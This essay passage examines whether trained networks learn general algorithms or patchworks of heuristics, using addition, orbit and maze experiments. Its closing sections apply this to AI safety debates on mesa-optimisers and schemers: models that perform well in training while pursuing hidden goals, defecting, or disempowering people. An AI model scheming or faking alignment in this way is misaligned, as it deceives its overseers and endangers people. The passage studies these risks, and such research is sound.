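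Even so, Newton's law appeared only when the researchers also limited how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how much of the variation in two kinds of quantity could be explained by a linear formula applied to the network's activity.

| Past positions the network sees | Gravitational force | Shape of the orbit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

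A network given a long history of a planet's positions fits an ellipse to the path and continues along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. When given only two positions, the network represents the gravitational force instead. The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse reduces the effect of noise.

The ellipse is one compact rule that works for every orbit in Liu and colleagues' training data, though they present it as curve fitting that misses the underlying law. So a network that hasn't learned Newton's law need not contain a patchwork of heuristics. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set-up than Vafa and colleagues, with one planet at a time and the same gravitational strength in every system. A linear formula that recovers the force doesn't prove that the network uses the force to make its predictions.

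### The same picture from different networks

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued more broadly for patchwork. They compared pairs of small networks that draw nearly the same picture, such as a skull. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred one network in each pair by repeatedly choosing variants they liked, and the researchers used gradient descent to train the other to copy the finished picture. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth, whereas similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture.

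Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because it handles one concept in several unconnected places, and entangled because separate concepts interfere with each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. However, each network in their detailed comparison learned a single picture, so its training never rewarded learning how skulls can vary. The shared adder in Llama-3.1-8B and the multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that training on varied data can produce more reuse than these networks showed.

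### Older models and imperfect tools

The language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the arithmetic experiments required them to answer in a single token, without written working. Models of late 2026 prove theorems that had been open for decades. A model that uses heuristics to add in one pass can still carry out a long procedure by writing down each step and reading it back. Finding heuristics in an older model therefore doesn't establish a limit on what such systems can do, and a model's strong results in mathematics are not enough to identify the method it uses internally.

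The tools can also make one algorithm look like many separate pieces. The method that Lindsey and colleagues used looks for features that are rarely active. If a model represented the last digit of a number as a point on a circle, the method might split that circle into ten features. A rotation that adds two digits might then look like a lookup table of 100 digit pairs. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku could therefore be part of a real lookup table or a fragment of a smoother computation.

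Other methods can miss parts of an algorithm. Feucht and colleagues kept only neurons above a chosen threshold, and most of the remaining errors came from sums of two large numbers. They suspect the threshold excluded neurons with long periods. Singh and colleagues' four questions cannot fully capture a rule with five conditions, so some unexplained neurons in OthelloGPT may follow rules only slightly longer.

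Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Their graphs also contain uninterpreted error terms for activity that the substitute features fail to reproduce. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so if the important step in an algorithm is selecting which earlier token to attend to, the graph would show how the model used the information from that token but not how it selected the token.

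## What each outcome implies for generalisation

A network's training loss depends only on its answers to the training examples. If every training sum uses numbers below 100, two networks can both reach zero loss while one answers 147 + 238 with 385 and the other with 85. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *You Are What You Eat* (2025). Pakman and colleagues point out that the training set alone can't determine which solution generalises well, because that also depends on which new inputs the network will receive. Bushnaq's theorem covers new kinds of input, but only for a learner that keeps receiving correct answers.

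### Broad failures and patchy ones

The carry procedure and the 500 rules give the same answers on numbers below 100, but their errors are very different when part of the solution is missing or slightly wrong. The table gives the number of wrong answers among the 10,000 possible sums.

| Fault | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| One range rule has limits that are too low by 1 | 1 |
| One range rule is missing | Up to 25 |
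| One last-digit rule is missing | Up to 100 |
| The procedure never carries | 6,975 |

The single error in the top row comes from two conflicting rules. Suppose the range rule that covers sums from 45 + 35 to 49 + 39 favours answers from 79 to 87 instead of 80 to 88. This affects only 49 + 39, where the last-digit rule favours answers ending in 8 and the range contains none. The network might then answer 78, 87 or 88.

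For larger numbers, such as 147 + 238, no range rule applies, but the last-digit rule for 7 and 8 still does, so the cluster would probably give an answer of the wrong size that ends in 5. A carry procedure that repeats the same step for every digit would get this and almost all other sums right. A network that had built the step separately for two columns would have no step for the third, and would fail on nearly all three-digit sums.

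A general procedure can also have an unreliable step. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) models this for one kind of carry, the "close carry", which occurs in about a fifth of columns. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p at 1 per cent, accuracy is 99 per cent for one close carry and 86 per cent for 15. Under this model, errors become steadily more common as sums get longer and don't cluster around particular numbers.

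### Why a cluster can pass an ordinary test

Test questions usually come from the same source as the training data, so they rarely fall outside what the heuristics cover. On a test of 1,000 random sums of two numbers below 100, a cluster that lacks one range rule would make only two or three mistakes. The test would have about a one in ten chance of including 49 + 39.

This happens in practice with carries that pass through several columns. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a small network that had a low loss but could not reliably add 445 and 555, where the carry from the units passes through both other columns. Long chains of carries are very rare in random sums. A carry starts in about 45 per cent of columns, and it passes through another column only if the digits there add up to nine, which happens 10 per cent of the time. The chance that a carry starts in a given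 column and passes through the next five is therefore 4.5 in a million.

### Compact but wrong

A network can also fit all its training data with one simple rule that is wrong elsewhere, which researchers call shortcut learning. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the agent gets the same reward whether it learns to go to red things or to doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that follows the colour rule always goes to the wrong things. The colour rule may be even simpler than the intended one, because colour is probably easier to detect than a door.

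Language models seem to use a shortcut of this kind for addition. They write the first digit of an answer before the rest, so they have to predict whether a carry will reach it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that they check only the next column. With two numbers, this is enough unless the digits in that column add up to nine, which is one of 19 possible totals. With four numbers, nine of the 37 possible totals leave the carry uncertain. If a model predicts the carry correctly in half the uncertain cases, and all totals are equally common, it gets the first digit right 97 per cent of the time with two numbers and 88 per cent with four. The paper reports that this rule accounts for how the accuracy of Mistral and Gemma declines as they add more numbers.

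Patchy errors don't prove that a network contains a cluster of heuristics, because a single rule can also produce them. Looking one column ahead is one rule that applies to every sum, yet its errors are patchy. The one-stage sorting networks also used one procedure, which worked on almost all random lists but failed on consecutive numbers.

More data does not always remove a shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a Bayesian learner that chooses between a simple solution and a more complex one that fits slightly better. With n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is roughly

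Δλ ln n − nΔL,

where Δλ is the difference in their learning coefficients and ΔL is the difference in their average loss. Suppose Δλ is 10 and ΔL is 0.001. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 117,000 examples. If both solutions fit perfectly, ΔL is zero and further examples of the same kind never reverse the preference. Gradient descent need not behave like this learner, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge.

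### Longer inputs

A carry procedure should work on longer numbers, so researchers often train networks on short sums and test them on long ones. But a longer sum differs from a short one in several ways at once. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) separates these differences for small transformers that learned two-digit addition.

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
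| Only the layout | 047+038=0085 |
| A third digit, with no carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 |
| A carry into the hundreds | 289+173=0462 |
| A carry into the thousands | 782+289=1071 |

A network that fails on the top row may have a working carry procedure that depends on the digits' positions. In the paper, the errors that remained at later stages depended systematically on the carry. That pattern is more informative than a single score for "three-digit sums".

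The details of a network's mistakes are also evidence of what it learned. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that when networks trained on shorter sums failed on 20-digit ones, almost all the failures involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. Nearly every random 20-digit sum meets that description, so we can learn little from this finding alone. The wrong digits are more informative. There were usually only a few in each wrong answer, mostly in the first two places, so the networks were still doing most of the addition correctly.

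A network that fails completely on long inputs may still have learned an algorithm. The graph networks that Ye and colleagues studied had learned a general method, but their number of layers limited how far it could reach.

### Rare structured inputs

Another test stays within the trained length but uses inputs that random sampling rarely produces. *Shattered Compositionality* took networks that scored above 97 per cent on ordinary sums of two, three or four numbers below 1,000. It then tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column, such as 999 + 999, sums of closely related numbers, and sums with results close to a digit boundary. The networks remained generally accurate, but they did worse when there were more numbers to add, especially on the large carries and the boundary cases.

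The training data may explain part of this decline. About 13 per cent of random pairs have the largest possible carry in every column, compared with roughly one in 9,000 random sets of four. A network trained on four numbers would therefore have had far fewer such examples to learn from.

This test works best when researchers predict which inputs the network will get wrong. The one-column rule allows such a prediction because it specifies the exact column totals that leave the carry in doubt. A cluster with arbitrary boundaries would fail on inputs that nobody could predict from the rules of addition.

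If a network fails, adding the rare cases to its training data can change the solution it learns. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) added examples with long chains of carries and borrows, and most of the resulting networks were more than 99.999 per cent accurate on problems with 5 to 15 digits.

### Removing parts and comparing seeds

Removing a component tests the pattern in the table of faults. Removing one range rule should cause errors in at most 25 sums, while removing the carry step should cause errors in almost 7,000. However, the result can mislead in both directions. If all 500 rules depend on the same neurons to read the digits, removing those neurons causes errors in every sum even though the solution is a cluster. If the network contains two copies of the carry step, removing one may change no answers.

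Experimenters can reduce this problem by changing the signal along one connection at a time. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* used this method, with controls, to confirm how representative networks handle carries across several digits and to rule out several other explanations. Such work shows how a network answers the questions in the experiment, but it can miss a backup circuit that becomes active only on other inputs.

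Networks trained from different random seeds should disagree on unfamiliar inputs if they learned clusters with loose boundaries, because the clusters would differ from seed to seed. If they all learned the same algorithm, they should agree even when they are wrong. In the same study, 46 networks differed in seed, depth, number of digits and operation, but the accurate ones shared the same basic circuit.

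Agreement between networks trained from different seeds fits the idea that the task has one natural solution for this kind of network, but a shared shortcut would also produce agreement. For example, every agent trained in mazes with red doors might learn to look for red. Disagreement is ambiguous too, because different seeds can lead to different general algorithms.

### Learned search or stored heuristics

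These questions matter for a dispute in AI safety about whether training could produce a network with goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. They call a trained network that searches this way a mesa-optimiser.

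A preference for compact solutions may lead a network to learn a general algorithm. Suppose the training task is to find the way through one long maze. Storing every turn takes many bits, whereas a procedure that can solve any maze may take fewer. A learner that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore learn the general procedure, even though it has only seen one maze.

Variety in the training data could have the same effect. Hubinger and colleagues consider N situations that each require a different response. Training has a budget of P bits, where each bit halves the number of possible responses. It spends f(x) bits to build a search that contributes x bits in every situation, and divides the rest among stored heuristics. Each situation then receives

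(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. If every bit of search costs 50 bits to build, search is worthwhile once there are more than 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One assumption is that the situations have nothing in common, whereas heuristics in real networks often share parts.

They also give reasons why training might not produce search. A penalty on running time favours answers worked out in advance. Search may also be hard for gradient descent to find, because it may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. They conjecture that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimiser. However, a later essay, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that even a heavy penalty on running time would not rule out deceptive models.

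The architecture also affects whether a network learns search. An ordinary network cannot loop, so search saves less space in it than in a program and takes up layers that heuristics could have used. Hubinger and colleagues expected the ability to store and recall information to favour search, and models that write down intermediate steps have that ability.

Experiments on learned algorithms test two premises of this argument. The work on volume tests whether networks tend to learn compact solutions, and its results are mixed. The work on parity and staircases tests whether gradient descent can reach a compact solution, which depends heavily on whether useful intermediate steps exist. But neither shows that search is the most compact solution to realistic tasks. The carry procedure and the trigonometric method for modular addition are both general algorithms, and neither searches for anything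 or has an objective.

If a network did learn to search, its errors could be more serious than those of a cluster of heuristics. An agent with patchy maze heuristics might get lost in an unfamiliar maze, but one that searches for red objects would find an efficient route to a red object even when the intended goal was something else.

### Whether simplicity favours hidden goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as a way to gain power for some other goal. Many different goals could motivate this, so training could produce a schemer with a very simple one. The intended goal is fixed and may be more complex. If training favours simplicity, it might therefore favour schemers over models that pursue the intended goal.

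Carlsmith examines what "simple" means here. It could mean that the network's algorithm would be short if written in a programming language, or that the algorithm uses few of the network's parameters. Calling a hypothesis simple could also just mean that it was likely to begin with, but then simplicity can't explain why it is likely.

A schemer's simpler goal appears to save very few parameters. Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so each concept takes at most about a million. But a schemer also needs to understand honesty, so it must represent the concept too. The only possible saving is in connecting a concept to the model's goals. If the model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, an efficient code can identify each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about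 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why simplicity matters. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other work, the effect is negligible. If the probability of training finding a solution were proportional to its volume, 50 bits would make a solution about 10<sup>15</sup> times as likely. But a schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect. If that reasoning took more than 50 bits, the model without a hidden goal would have the advantage.

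Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small. He notes that if simplicity alone determined the goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might instead learn to maximise hydrogen, because that goal was easier to encode. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because they don't account for the path that training takes.

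### What to count

Counting arguments start from the number of possible goals instead of their simplicity. In the strict version Carlsmith describes, far more schemers than non-schemers would perform well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer. He doesn't rely on this version, because training may favour some kinds of model over others. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant. Training could overcome odds of 2<sup>100</sup> to 1 in 100 steps if each step halved the set of possible goals.

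Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so unless we have a good reason to think training avoids them all, we should give substantial weight to the possibility that it produces one. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions. They point to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> different functions fit those examples. Almost all of them get nearly all the remaining questions wrong. If the counting argument were right, the network should therefore fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do generalise.

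Critics, including Hubinger, reply that this example should count algorithms or weight settings instead of functions. By the padding argument, far more weight settings can produce a simple function than a complicated one, so successful generalisation is unsurprising. Belrose and Pope respond that the claim about schemers then becomes empirical, and that nobody has shown that more weight settings produce schemers than other models.

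Both replies seem right. Counting functions gives the wrong prediction for addition, so it is a poor guide to what training produces. Counting weight settings is more reasonable, but researchers have not measured the total volume of weight space that each competing mechanism occupies, even for addition, where they know what to look for. Training also doesn't follow volume exactly, so a correct count would still leave out how easily training finds each mechanism.

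The comparison with addition shows only that training avoids solutions that fail on new examples from the same source. A schemer would do well on those examples, and so would a complete cluster of addition rules. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* similarly argues that different motivations can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but very different behaviour once a model is in use.

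Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of reasoning involved in scheming hard to learn. The evidence that networks learn shallow pieces first gives this some support, but shallow pieces can build on one another, and a model can write out its reasoning.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers one route to deceptive alignment, in which a model knowingly pursues an unintended long-term goal and disempowers people to achieve it. The paper rates this route "very unlikely to plausible", depending partly on the model's inductive biases.

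### One motive or many

A model could have many narrow motives instead of one general one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares schemers with two other kinds of model that could also earn the highest reward in training. One seeks reward, or something closely tied to it, in every situation. The other has a "kludge" of narrow motives, such as one for passing software tests and another for pleasing the system that scores its answers.

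The essay's argument for expecting general motives resembles Pope's argument about circuits. A general motive gains strength from every situation and also works in new ones, while a narrow motive gains strength only from the situations it applies to. Speed may favour a kludge of narrow motives, because the model can then act without working out how each action serves a distant goal. It is also highly plausible, according to the essay, that training will use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motive for each could be enough.

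Raventós and colleagues' networks learned more general methods when they were trained on more tasks. It is an open question whether a model's motives also become more general as the variety of rewards increases.
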